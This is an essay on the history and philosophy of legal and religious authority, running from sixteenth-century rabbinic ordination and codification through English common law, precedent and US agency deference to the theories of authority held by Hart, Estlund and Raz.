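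They relied on Maimonides, who had written that the sages of the Land of Israel could ordain someone by agreement even if none of them was ordained. He reasoned that God had promised, through the prophet Isaiah, to restore Israel's judges, so there had to be a way to do it. Their letter, which Ibn Ḥabib preserves in *Kuntres ha-semikhah (Notebook on Ordination)*, ends with that promise. It also gives a more practical reason. Under Torah law, God punishes some sins with excision, but a flogging by a properly ordained court releases the sinner from that penalty. Without such a court, they complained, people who want to repent ask what the point would be. This probably mattered most to refugees who had lived outwardly as Christians in Spain and Portugal.

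The Safed scholars sent the letter to Jerusalem, with an ordination for its leading rabbi, Levi ibn Habib. He refused the ordination and wrote a long reply. Maimonides had ended the passage about ordination in his code with the words "this matter still needs to be settled". According to Halakha of the Day's *rabbi levi ibn habib and the rabbinical ordination debate* (2015), ibn Habib inferred from this that a majority was not enough. Safed had more rabbis than Jerusalem, so a simple count would have favoured Berab. Another objection was that the ordained would become an elite with power over all Jews, at the expense of every other rabbi.

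The argument became personal, and ibn Habib accused Berab of wanting power. His notebook contains a passage, apparently by Berab, boasting that the writer had ruled for five thousand Jewish households in Fez at eighteen, before he had a beard, and that his name had never changed. The remark about his name was probably a jab at ibn Habib, who, as YUTorah notes, had been forcibly baptised in Portugal.

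Neither side thought that learning alone was enough. Berab was just as learned the day before his colleagues signed the letter, and nobody believed he could have ordained himself. The Safed scholars thought their agreement gave him the authority he lacked. But a majority vote binds the members of a court, and there was no court yet. The two sides disagreed about whether the rabbis of Safed could create one by outvoting the rabbis of Jerusalem, so another vote could not settle the dispute. If Maimonides meant that everyone had to agree, ibn Habib's refusal was enough to defeat the ordination, even if his arguments were bad.

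Ibn Habib claimed that the Safed scholars had never intended to go ahead without the scholars of Jerusalem, and that some of the Safed elders withdrew after seeing his proofs. He was not a neutral witness, but they had sent him the letter to sign. Berab ordained several others anyway, including Joseph Karo, before his opponents defeated him. Muslim jurists had similar difficulty deciding whose agreement made a consensus.

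### Karo's set table

Karo had more success with a book. He had left Spain as a child during the expulsion, and he complained that the migrations had turned one Torah into many, because settled communities and newcomers followed different rules. In the *Beit Yosef*, which took him twenty years, he collected the opinions of 32 leading authorities and decided between them mainly by counting. If Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel had all discussed a question, he normally followed the majority. If only two had discussed it and disagreed, he consulted five more. Karo admitted that the proper method was to examine the Talmudic proofs, but said it would take too long.

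The lifetimes of the three main authorities did not overlap, so unlike the judges of the Sanhedrin, they could not change each other's minds before their opinions were counted. One of them, Asher, had forbidden judges to rule from a code they could not check, yet his opinions were now used to decide the rulings in a new code.

Karo then put his conclusions, without the sources, into the Shulchan Arukh, or "set table". He divided it into thirty parts so that readers could read it all every month, and he wanted young students to memorise it. But he did not share Maimonides' hope that one book could replace the rest. He had called earlier summaries "a short and a long road" because they did not teach readers where the rules came from. He regarded the *Beit Yosef* as his main work.

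Printing made it easy to ignore this. A press in Venice printed all four volumes of the Shulchan Arukh in 1565, two years after Karo finished it, and printers reissued it several times before he died in 1575. A rabbi could now own the conclusions without the much longer work that explained them.

Moses Isserles, in Poland, was compiling a similar collection when the *Beit Yosef* reached him, and he first thought of giving up. He continued because Karo had left out much of the law of German and Polish Jews, and because he thought the law should follow later authorities, who had been able to consider what the earlier ones said. He added these views to the Shulchan Arukh as glosses, which he called a tablecloth. Isserles told judges that they could depart from his decisions too, since a judge must go by what he sees with his own eyes, but many people consult a code to avoid deciding for themselves.

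His teacher, Shalom Shakhna, had refused to write a code for a related reason. He thought that if the law follows the most recent authorities, judges will feel bound by the most recent code and lose their freedom to decide the case in front of them.

Solomon Luria, a relative of Isserles, objected to deciding the law by Karo's *Beit Yosef* and also rejected Maimonides' code. He would not believe one author over another, however much they differed in stature. Posen Library's *The History of the Shulḥan ‘arukh and Its Popularization* quotes him as writing that "In every case, the Talmud is the ultimate arbiter". In his own work, he set out the authorities, compared their readings and only then decided. According to *The Codification of Jewish Law on the Cusp of Modernity* (2022), this work was better suited to the study hall than to rabbis who needed a quick answer, who used Karo's book with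 Isserles' notes. Luria's method was probably the better way to find out what the Talmud requires, but few rabbis could have used it for every routine question.

### The Maharal's case for reasoned error

Judah Loew, the rabbi of Prague known as the Maharal, who died in 1609, went further than Luria. He complained that a set table now awaited everyone, great and small, and the learned had no advantage at it. He thought his own generation was worse than the reciters who, according to the Talmud, destroy the world by ruling from the Mishnah, because the Mishnah at least leads into the Talmud, whereas people now ruled from lists of conclusions that were never meant for study. He was sure that Maimonides would never have written his code if he had known how people would use it. Guttel points out that Maimonides had said he wanted readers to need no other book on Jewish law.

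The Maharal then argued that it is better to rule from the Talmud and perhaps get it wrong than to rule from a single book without knowing the reasons. He held that God loves the scholar who follows his own reason even when it misleads him, while the one who copies from the book "walks like a blind man upon the path". He does not say outright that the copied ruling is correct, but the comparison would be trivial if it were wrong.

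His argument depends on his belief that God created people to labour in the Torah and that a commandment is properly kept only with understanding. In Abraham's illustration, someone who breaks the Sabbath because of his own honest reasoning is therefore better than someone who keeps it only because a sage told him to. Many people would accept this about a person's own conduct, but rabbis also rule for others. The Maharal ruled on the case of a "chained woman", who could not obtain a divorce. If a rabbi wrongly tells such a woman that she is free, her next marriage is adulterous however hard he thought about the ruling, so she has good reason to prefer a rabbi who copies the right answer.

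The argument also has limited support in the Talmud. The Maharal quotes Rava's saying that a judge has only what his eyes see. Rava was talking about students who had studied a ruling of his and found a flaw in it, so his advice does not show that a judge who has found no flaw should prefer his own view. Abraham instead cites the Talmud's report that the law does not follow Rabbi Meir, the cleverest scholar of his generation, because his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. Abraham takes this to mean that people should rule by what they understand, even if they miss the truth. But the Talmud adds that Meir could argue convincingly for either side, so his colleagues may have been unable to tell which of his arguments were sound.

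A better defence of the Maharal is based on the effect of judges' reasoning over many cases, not just one. When a judge gives reasons, others can find and correct his mistakes, as Resh Lakish used to do for Yohanan. If every judge copies from the book, they all repeat its mistakes, and nobody is left who could notice them. This is a good reason for a community to have some scholars who work from the sources, but it doesn't require every judge to do so. It is also an argument that reasoning leads to fewer errors in the end, which was not why the Maharal valued it.

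Abraham, who largely agrees with the Maharal, limits the duty of independent judgement to scholars who can decide from the proofs. One of Abraham's readers has since cited the Maharal against rulings by AI. The Maharal himself asked how a generation that did not know the Talmud was supposed to decide the law, and answered only that the situation was lamentable and that he hoped the Messiah would come soon. Ibn Migash had the same low opinion of his contemporaries, but he had an answer for people who needed a ruling promptly.

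### Searching the responsa

In 1963 Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began a project to make the responsa searchable by computer. It later moved to Bar-Ilan University, and the Bar-Ilan Responsa Project now covers the Bible, the Talmud, the main codes and commentaries, and tens of thousands of responsa. Before this, a rabbi looking for a precedent depended on his memory, his colleagues and printed indexes, whose editors had decided what each responsum was about. Full-text search could also find a remark made in passing in an answer to another question. Hebrew writers leave out most vowels and attach words such as "and", "the" and "from" to the next word, so the programmers had to write software that matched the many forms a single word can take.

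With the database, a student could find in minutes a source that the successors of Rav Yosef, the "owner of the wheat", might have spent a lifetime learning to locate. It also helped with some of the worries in the letter to ibn Migash, since a rabbi could check whether an author had later changed his mind or others had disagreed, if the database included the relevant books.

But the software searched for words, and rabbis need to find similar cases. For example, whether a Jew may switch on an incandescent bulb on the Sabbath depends partly on old discussions of heating metal until it glows. A search for "electricity" will not find them, and a rabbi who thinks of searching for hot metal has already done much of the legal reasoning. Search results also show a sentence without the rest of the answer. The author may have permitted something only because the questioner was poor, or because several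 doubts combined in that case.

A longer list of authorities could not settle a dispute either. Karo usually counted three, and a rabbi with the database could count a hundred, but ninety of them might have copied the same earlier book. Under Asher's rule, a judge who had overlooked an earlier ruling had to retract his own if he read the earlier one and agreed with it. The database made earlier rulings much easier to find, but the judge still had to know enough to decide whether he agreed.

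Maimonides and Karo had left names and arguments out of their codes to give readers a single answer. Database searches restored both, returning arguments that often contradicted each other, with their authors' names attached. The posek still had to choose between them, apply his choice to the person who had asked, and issue the ruling under his own name.

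## Common law from the end of trial by ordeal to the courts' refusal to defer to agencies

Until the early thirteenth century, English courts asked for the kind of sign that Rabbi Joshua had refused. The BBC's *Trial by ordeal* describes the case of Ailward, who broke into a neighbour's house to collect a debt and was accused of theft. The court had him tied up and thrown into a pond. Sinking would have meant that God had declared him innocent, but he floated, so his punishers gouged out his eyes and mutilated his genitals. In the other common test, the accused carried a red-hot iron bar for about three metres. He was judged innocent if the wound healed cleanly within three days and guilty if it festered.

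Courts turned to God when people could not settle a case. A rule from the time of Charlemagne's dynasty, quoted by CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, told judges to leave doubtful cases to God's judgment. The heavenly voice that chose Hillel's school had a similar role, since the rabbis could not agree on how to count the two sides. In England a local jury normally gave its opinion first, and suspects faced the ordeal of water or iron only if the jurors thought the accusation was sound. Even so, many suspects passed, perhaps most, according to Anand's *The Origins, Early History and Evolution of the English Criminal Trial Jury*. People may have known that breathing out would help them pass the water ordeal by sinking, and a priest with doubts about the case could let the iron cool.

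### The ban of 1215

The fiercest opponent of ordeals was Peter the Chanter, a theologian in Paris who died in 1197. Baldwin (1961), in *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals*, describes his two main objections. The first was that the Bible forbids people to put God to the test, and an ordeal demands a miracle whenever a court has a hard case. The second was that ordeals gave wrong answers. Peter told of two English pilgrims who parted on the way back from Jerusalem. The one who got home first was charged with murdering the other, failed the water test and was hanged. Shortly afterwards, the supposed victim came home. Peter also noticed that when three men had to carry the same iron, the last one had the best chance of passing. A father told him that he had tested all his sons in water before choosing one to undergo the ordeal for the family.

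In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Innocent III, forbade the clergy to bless the water or iron used in ordeals. The text, translated in the Medieval Sourcebook, did not forbid lay courts to keep using ordeals, but without a priest nobody could claim that the result came from God. Innocent's motives are unclear. *From Ordeal to Jury* (2015) points out that priests earned good money from ordeals, so the Church lost income and influence through the ban. The rabbis in the oven story, by contrast, gained power by rejecting the heavenly voice, so their motives are easier to suspect.

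The rabbis and the bishops both stopped signs from deciding cases. The rabbis were deciding a question of law, and they ignored a voice they believed was genuine. An ordeal instead answered a question of fact, such as whether Ailward was a thief, and Peter thought the devil had invented the procedure. A closer Jewish parallel to the ordeal is the biblical test in which a woman suspected of adultery drank bitter water. According to the Mishnah, Rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai ended the test when adulterers became too common.

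Baldwin also retells a story from Reims that is closer to the story of the oven. During a drought, Christians carried relics around the city for three days, but no cloud appeared. The head of the synagogue offered to carry the Torah around instead, promising that his community would convert if no rain fell within three days. Some Christians wanted to accept. A scholar named Alberic, who must have considered that it might rain, stopped them because he would not stake the true faith on the result. Like Joshua, he refused to let a sign settle a question of doctrine.

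### Twelve neighbours instead

The rabbis already had majority voting when they rejected the heavenly voice, but English judges had nothing ready to replace the ordeal. The BBC dates the trial jury from Henry III's order of 26 January 1219, but according to Anand, that year's instructions only told judges what to do with suspects in the meantime. People strongly suspected of serious crimes were to stay in prison, those accused of middling crimes could go into exile, and the rest had to give pledges of good conduct. The prisons could not have held everyone for long. In 1220 the judges offered one suspect a choice between indefinite imprisonment and a final verdict from a jury. He chose the jury, and within about two years judges were using juries for most of the cases that had once gone to the ordeal.

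The accused had to agree to trial by jury, because the verdict would come from men and not from God. Many refused, and from 1275 the law sent them to a harsh prison on bread and water until they gave in. Officials later misread the law's word for "prison" as "punishment", and by the 1300s they were piling weights on suspects who would not accept a jury. Some let themselves be crushed to death, since a man who died unconvicted could leave his property to his family. The judges evidently thought they needed the accused's consent, even though consent obtained this way is worth very little.

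Early jurors lived near the crime and were supposed to know what had happened or to find out. Judges seldom questioned their verdicts, partly because the judges had not seen the information behind them, and the jurors, like the ordeal, usually gave no reasons. Over the following centuries, juries kept this authority even as they lost the knowledge that had justified it. By the sixteenth century, jurors relied mainly on witnesses in court. In the later eighteenth century, judges stopped them from using anything they had heard outside court. Local knowledge was once the reason for choosing a juror, but it is now a concern, and modern courts tell jurors not to look for information about the case at all.

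### Coke and the king

Juries decided what had happened, and judges decided what the law was. Richard Bancroft, the Archbishop of Canterbury, told King James I that the judges were only his delegates, so he could take any case away from them and decide it himself. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice of the Common Pleas, told the king that he could not.

BAILII's *Prohibitions Del Roy* reprints Coke's account of the argument. James argued that law rests on reason, and that judges were not the only people who could reason. Coke replied that God had given the king excellent knowledge and great natural gifts, but that the king was not learned in the laws of England. He said that cases about people's lives and property depended on "the artificial reason and judgment of law", by which he meant reasoning learned like a craft, through long study and experience. James took offence and said that this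 would put him under the law, which it was treason to assert. Coke answered with a line from the medieval jurist Bracton, that the king should be under no man, but under God and the law.

Coke's account of the meeting favours him, perhaps too much. He dates it to Sunday 10 November 1607, but that day was a Tuesday, and some historians place the meeting a year later. In another report, James raised his fist and Coke fell on all fours to beg for pardon. The High Court of Australia's *Selden Society Lecture Sir Edward Coke* (2015) calls Coke too inconsistent to be a "hero judge". However, his argument matters more than how he behaved, because later lawyers took it from his written account.

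The argument from learning excludes only a king who has not studied law, and James was a scholarly man who could have studied it. Coke had another argument, which would have applied even if James had done so. If a judge made a mistake, a higher court could correct it, but if the king gave judgment himself, the losing party had no remedy, because nobody could proceed against the king. Coke also insisted that the court gave the judgment even when the king was sitting in it.

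For Coke, then, deciding cases required both learning and office. A barrister's opinion bound nobody, even if he knew more law than the judges. The king could not decide cases himself, although he appointed the judges. James showed that office mattered in 1616, when he dismissed Coke from the bench and so ended his power to decide cases.

Coke also enforced the rule that nobody may judge his own case. In 1610 he heard the case of Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine whom the College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned for practising in London without its licence. The college's censors had examined Bonham and found him unfit. They knew far more medicine than Coke did, and they may have been right. But half of such fines went to the college, so Coke held that its officers could not judge a dispute to which they were a party.

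The rule is older than Coke. The Lateran Council that ended clerical blessing of ordeals had also tried to prevent church superiors from acting as both accuser and judge. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, who had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The Lords did not believe that the shares had influenced him, but they set his decision aside anyway. The banks that wanted Judge Scheindlin to step down relied on an American rule derived from this one.

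### Hobbes and Hale

Thomas Hobbes thought that Coke had confused wisdom with authority. In his *Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws of England*, published posthumously in 1681, the philosopher says that "It is not wisdom, but authority that makes a law." He adds that anyone who applies his reason to the study of law may become as fit to judge as Coke, but that Coke was a judge because the king had made him one. Hobbes had already argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that long study may only strengthen a mistake, since the more people build on false foundations, the greater the ruin. Learned lawyers also disagree with each other, so if their learning made the law, there would be as many laws as lawyers.

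Matthew Hale, who became chief justice of the King's Bench in 1671, read the dialogue in manuscript and wrote a reply. He accepted that everyone has reason, but argued that people become good at mathematics or medicine by applying it to the subject for years. He thought law was harder than most subjects because general ideas of right and wrong have to fit endlessly different circumstances. In his view, people skilled in abstract theories of justice often make poor judges because they lose touch with ordinary cases. He also thought experience reveals effects of a rule that nobody could foresee, so he preferred a law that had governed a kingdom well for four or five hundred years to a new theory of his own.

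Hale's preference is sensible, but a bad rule can also last a long time. English courts went on pressing suspects to death for roughly four hundred years, until 1741. His reply also leaves much of Hobbes's position unrefuted. Hale agreed that the king and Parliament make statutes, and he did not claim that a learned man could make himself a judge. A king could accept both Hale's argument for appointing trained judges and Hobbes's argument that people must obey the judges the king appoints.

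Hobbes and the common lawyers disagreed more sharply about old decisions. In *Leviathan*, he wrote that a judge who later thinks he was wrong should decide the next such case differently, because "No man's error becomes his own law". Common law courts came to follow almost the opposite rule.

### How a precedent works

In 1932 the House of Lords heard the case of May Donoghue, who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract on which to sue. By three votes to two, the Lords held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care for the consumer's safety when no one will have a reasonable chance to inspect its goods before they reach her. The rule a court needs to decide a case is its holding, which binds later courts. Anything else in the judges' opinions is a dictum. If one of the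 Lords had remarked on what would have happened with a clear bottle, later judges could have found the remark helpful or ignored it.

A judge with a new case first checks which court decided the earlier one. A lower court must follow the holdings of the higher courts in its own system. A higher court does not have to follow a lower one, and decisions from other countries can persuade a court but not bind it. The judge then works out what the earlier court held and compares the facts. In 1935 judges in London, hearing an appeal from Australia, applied the snail case to a man who had developed dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. At about the same time, an English judge refused to apply it to a car windscreen that had shattered about a year after the sale, because there had been time to examine the glass and something else might have weakened it. Finding a difference that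 takes a case outside the earlier holding is called distinguishing. A court with the power to do so can also overrule the earlier decision by declaring that its rule is no longer the law.

The 1932 opinions don't settle whether the holding covers only ginger beer, all food and drink, or anything a factory makes. A lawyer who had memorised every reported case would find the one about the snail at once, but would still have to decide whether underwear is similar enough to bottled ginger beer for the ruling to apply. Early rabbinic teachers warned students against extending a ruling to other cases by comparison, but common law judges do so every day. This also gives them some freedom, because a judge who dislikes a precedent can look for a difference between the cases and hope that a higher court agrees it matters.

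### Following decisions that may be wrong

A judge cannot avoid a precedent by distinguishing it when the facts are the same. In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), a tramway company asked the House of Lords to reconsider how much a council had to pay when it bought out such a company, a question the Lords had settled four years earlier. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, refused to reopen it. He admitted that following a mistaken decision might cause hardship in a particular case, but thought it would be far worse if every question of law were always open to fresh argument. The Lords could no longer correct their own mistakes about the law, and people who wanted a rule changed had to go to Parliament.

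Gamliel had given much the same reason for banning Eliezer, but a court can seek to end disputes without keeping every mistake for ever. In 1966 the Lords announced, in a Practice Statement, that they would normally follow their earlier decisions but would depart from one when it seemed right to do so. They said that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. They also promised to bear in mind that people had relied on the old decisions when making contracts and arranging their property and taxes. This applied only to the Lords, so lower courts still had to follow a Lords decision that they thought was wrong.

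The American Supreme Court made this division of labour plain in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989). Some investors had agreed to take any dispute with their broker to private arbitration, but later wanted to sue in court. A 1953 Supreme Court decision supported their right to sue, but newer decisions had undermined its reasoning, so an appeal court treated it as obsolete and sent the investors to arbitration. The Supreme Court agreed that the old decision was wrong and overruled it, but criticised the appeal court for not following it while it still stood. A lower court must follow a precedent that directly applies, even if later cases have rejected the reasons for it, and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court.

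The appeal court had correctly predicted the law but still exceeded its authority. Judges in this position are a little like the rebellious elder. They may write that a precedent is mistaken, and often do, but they may not decide the case as if it had been overruled. Rava, by contrast, told his students that if they found a flaw in one of his rulings after his death, they should not follow it.

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts should re-examine convictions from state courts, Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the justices had the last word despite making mistakes, and that they seemed infallible only because no higher court could correct them. He thought that a higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of their own reversals of state courts. Akiva thought that a court's mistaken calendar was still the true calendar, whereas on Jackson's view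 a mistaken ruling is still mistaken, even though the parties cannot appeal it.

### Why a textbook does not bind

Hale, in his history of the common law, ranked judges' decisions below statutes but above the opinion of any private person. His reasons were that kings choose judges for their learning, that judges swear to follow the law, that they have the best help in reaching a decision, and that their judgments stand until a court reverses them. A scholar may equal or surpass a judge in learning, but the other advantages come from the judge's position and the way courts work.

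English courts did treat a few old books, including Coke's, as authorities on what the law had been in their authors' day. For newer books, the convention was that a barrister should not cite a living author as an authority. He could present the author's argument as his own, and the judge would consider it on its merits. One explanation is that a living author might change his mind, or might still be arguing cases for clients who would benefit from what he wrote. The convention was almost the reverse of the Shia preference for a living jurist, though an author's death did not make his book binding either. By 1947 Alfred Denning, then a judge, could write that the convention had long been discredited.

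Robert Megarry had co-written a leading textbook on land law before he became a judge, and in *Cordell v Second Clanfield Properties* (1969) a barrister cited it to him. Megarry said that his becoming a judge gave the book no extra weight. Unlike a judge, an author surveys a whole subject and has years to reconsider. But the author may drift towards his own preconceptions, with no opponent to attack them and no detailed set of facts to test them against. Megarry trusted law that two sides had argued over, much as Rabbi Yohanan trusted the rulings that Resh Lakish had attacked. Megarry had the same knowledge as author and as judge, so knowledge cannot explain why his judgments carried more weight than his book.

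Scholars can still win arguments against judges. In 1985 the Lords held that a woman who bought a video recorder believing it was stolen had not committed an attempted crime, since nobody could prove that it was. Glanville Williams, a Cambridge professor, attacked the decision in an article. A year later the Lords used the Practice Statement to overrule the decision, in the case of a man who had carried harmless powder that he believed was illegal drugs. Lord Bridge, who had been in the earlier majority, wrote that the Practice Statement was "an effective abandonment of our pretension to infallibility". He thanked Williams for his help, while noting that the article's language had not been moderate. Although Williams was right, trial judges had to follow the 1985 decision until the Lords overruled it.

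### Three ways to treat an expert agency

Government agencies are harder to classify than professors because they have both expert staff and official duties. The US Congress often passes a statute on a technical subject, such as air pollution, and puts an agency in charge of administering it. When the agency and a company disagree about what the statute means, a court has to decide how much weight to give the agency's reading.

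Jackson gave one answer in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Employees at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent on the premises in case of fire, free to sleep or play pool. The official who enforced the wage statute had published his view of when waiting counts as work. Jackson wrote that such a view did not bind a court, but that judges could properly turn to it for guidance and that it might have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Its weight depended on how thorough the official had been, how good his reasoning was and whether he had been consistent.

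This is more than the professors of legal ethics got from Scheindlin. A judge who finds an official's reasoning convincing is simply agreeing with it, but thoroughness and consistency also help her decide whether to trust an official whose conclusions she cannot fully check. To that extent, Skidmore lets her give weight to the official's judgement because it is his, though she must still make up her own mind. She could reasonably ask how thorough and consistent any other adviser is, including the language models that some judges now consult.

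In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court went much further. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a dirty machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. Under the Court's two-step test, a judge first used all the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had answered the question and, if it had, followed that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if she thought another reading was better. An agency could also change its reading later, and courts would have to accept the new one.

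### The herring boats

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this arrangement. A fisheries agency had required some Atlantic herring boats to pay for the observers they carried, at up to $710 a day. The statute let the agency require observers and made three other groups pay for theirs, but it did not mention herring boats. Lower courts upheld the rule, partly or wholly by deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but the lower courts had to keep applying what Chief Justice John Roberts called the Court's "crumbling precedents".

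Roberts, writing for six justices, relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He added that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving ambiguities in statutes. Many ambiguities have nothing to do with an agency's technical subject. When one does, the judge can learn from the agency's experts and from the parties without handing over the decision. Roberts thought deference least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned the extent of the agency's own power, an objection that somewhat resembles Coke's complaint about the College of Physicians.

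Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, thought that when Congress has left a question unanswered, it would usually want the agency to decide. She gave examples from real cases. One statute regulates any "protein" used as a biological product, and a court had to say when a chain of amino acids counts as one. Kagan did not know many judges who would feel confident answering that. Another statute protects "distinct" populations of endangered animals, and somebody had to decide whether Washington State's western gray squirrels were distinct from other western gray squirrels. Agencies have scientists, and they have seen how a term worked for other species. They also answer to a president, who answers to voters, while judges have no such accountability for policy choices.

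Much of the disagreement is over whether an unclear statute already has an answer. Roberts held that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, and that the judge's job is to find it. If so, the relevant knowledge is skill in reading statutes, which judges have plenty of. Kagan replied that in cases like the one about squirrels, Congress had not really fixed an answer. If she is right, nobody can find one by reading more carefully, and the choice should go to someone who knows the subject and whom voters can hold responsible. Muslim jurists had argued over a similar question, whether God had fixed an answer where no text settles the matter.

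Kagan's examples are strong evidence that some statutes do not answer every question that arises under them. A judge cannot work out from dictionaries and case law how much genetic difference makes a population distinct. A biologist can measure the difference, but biology alone does not show how much of it Congress meant to require. Roberts's claim about competence is therefore weak for questions of this kind, but his argument does not depend on it. If the 1946 statute gives the decision to the courts, it is theirs even when the agency knows more about the subject. Kagan denied that the statute does this, so she and Roberts also disagreed about how to read that text, and the majority's reading prevailed because it had six votes.

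The government had also argued that deferring to one agency keeps the law uniform across the country. Roberts answered that a uniform interpretation has little value if it is wrong. Halsbury would have disagreed, and the majority itself preferred a settled answer to a new search for the best one in cases already decided under Chevron. It left standing the earlier decisions that had upheld agency actions, including the one about polluting plants, and Roberts said that a court's reliance on Chevron was not enough reason to overrule them.

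Agencies kept some of their authority. Courts still accept an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them, and Congress can expressly let an agency define a term or choose a policy. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2025 applied the distinction between an agency's reading of a statute and its use of discretion that Congress has given it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over unwanted advertising by fax, the Court held that a trial judge had to interpret the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the communications agency's reading. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a planned railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's discretionary choices about how far an environmental report should go.

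## Philosophers on when superior knowledge gives authority

Kagan wanted courts to defer to agencies partly because agencies know more and partly because Congress had put them in charge. The political philosopher Richard B. Friedman separated these two reasons in a 1973 essay on the concept of authority. He distinguished being *an* authority, which means having special knowledge, from being *in* authority, which means holding a position that entitles one to decide.

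People consult an authority because they think some people know more than others and that they can tell who does. They put someone in authority because they need a decision but cannot agree on what to do. They may keep disagreeing with the decision as long as they comply. The rebellious elder, for example, could teach that the high court was wrong as long as he complied with its ruling. Later philosophers have debated whether being an authority can ever be enough to put someone in authority.

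People in authority can also be mistaken. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, explained how in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing against sceptics who thought that the law is simply whatever courts say it is. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) sets out his comparison with the scorer in a game. Nobody can challenge the scorer's ruling, so in one sense the score is whatever he says it is. But the game also has a scoring rule, which he has a duty to apply as well as he can. If he awards a goal when the ball stayed out, the goal counts, but he has still made a mistake.

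Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Nobody could accuse that scorer of a mistake, and nobody could know the scoring rule better than he did. Hart denied that courts play this game, although according to *Hart on Judicial Discretion* he accepted that the law has gaps and that judges make some new law when they fill them. He thought that a game can survive a few bad rulings, but that if the scorer keeps ignoring the rule, the players are no longer playing the same game. A scorer's decision can be final without being right, but people will accept his decisions as final only if he is right reasonably often.

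### What makes you boss?

In Hart's example, the game already has a scorer. David Estlund, an American political philosopher, asks how anyone gets that kind of authority, and denies that knowing best is enough. In 2006 he debated the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted people who understand economics to have more political power. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund wrote in his post for Cato Unbound (2006). He called the step from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

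To get from superior knowledge to authority, we would need a principle such as "whoever knows best may make laws and force others to obey them." Estlund argues that if this were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether it was. He thinks the argument gets no better if we replace the Catholics with economists.

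His own condition is that a claim to expertise can justify political power only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including those whose views are mistaken. Objections from the crazy or vicious do not count. He suspects that no claim that one group knows better than others would pass this test. For instance, an educated elite might share a bias that nobody has noticed yet, and a reasonable person could worry about this without being able to show that the bias exists.

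In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair objection to a simple appeal to numbers, since majorities give orders too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people and said his question could have a good answer.

Estlund's answer in *Democratic Authority* (2007) depends on knowledge more than his slogan suggests. If a vote had authority only because it was fair, a coin flip would have just as much, and hardly anyone would accept being governed that way. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer may not release a prisoner because he thinks the jury was wrong, and neighbours may not punish someone the jury acquitted. But the verdict has this force partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make juries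 fairly good at identifying the guilty. If juries decided at random, jailers would have little reason to respect their verdicts. On Estlund's view, a procedure must be better than chance and broadly acceptable to have authority, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one available.

Critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable views. Estlund's objection is also strongest against governments, which rule people who never agreed to be ruled. He says that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A Jew who chooses a posek, or a Shia believer who chooses a jurist, is in some ways more like the patient than a citizen, so Estlund's objection is less of a problem for them.

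### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, thought that knowing better sometimes gives a person authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) revisited his "service conception", the theory that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the theory into three theses, which are easiest to follow in an example from *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016). A man on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation, but he can tell another passenger, whom we will call Ann, what to do.

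Under the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person it directs. Ann already has a strong reason to save the man, so the doctor's instructions should help her do that. He should not use the emergency to make her run personal errands for him, such as fetching his coat.

Under the *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that the doctor has authority over Ann is to show that she will probably better follow the reasons she already has by treating his instructions as binding than by working things out for herself. The doctor meets this condition because, on her own, she might press too gently or in the wrong place.

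Under the *pre-emption thesis*, the doctor's instruction replaces the reasons he was supposed to take into account. Suppose he tells Ann to press harder and she worries about breaking a rib. He has already allowed for that risk, so if she eases off, she counts it twice and will probably do worse. His instruction doesn't replace reasons outside its scope, so she can still take it into account if the cabin fills with smoke.

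Critics object that Ann can't tell when an instruction is bad enough to ignore unless she thinks about each one, which is what she was supposed to stop doing. Raz replied that she should look out only for clear mistakes, and that a clear mistake need not be a large one. In his example of a long addition, if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. But an error of several thousand may be impossible to spot without redoing the whole sum. The rabbis who discussed judges calling right "left" could have drawn this distinction, because a scholar might see at once that a ruling was wrong, or only suspect it after a long argument of his own.

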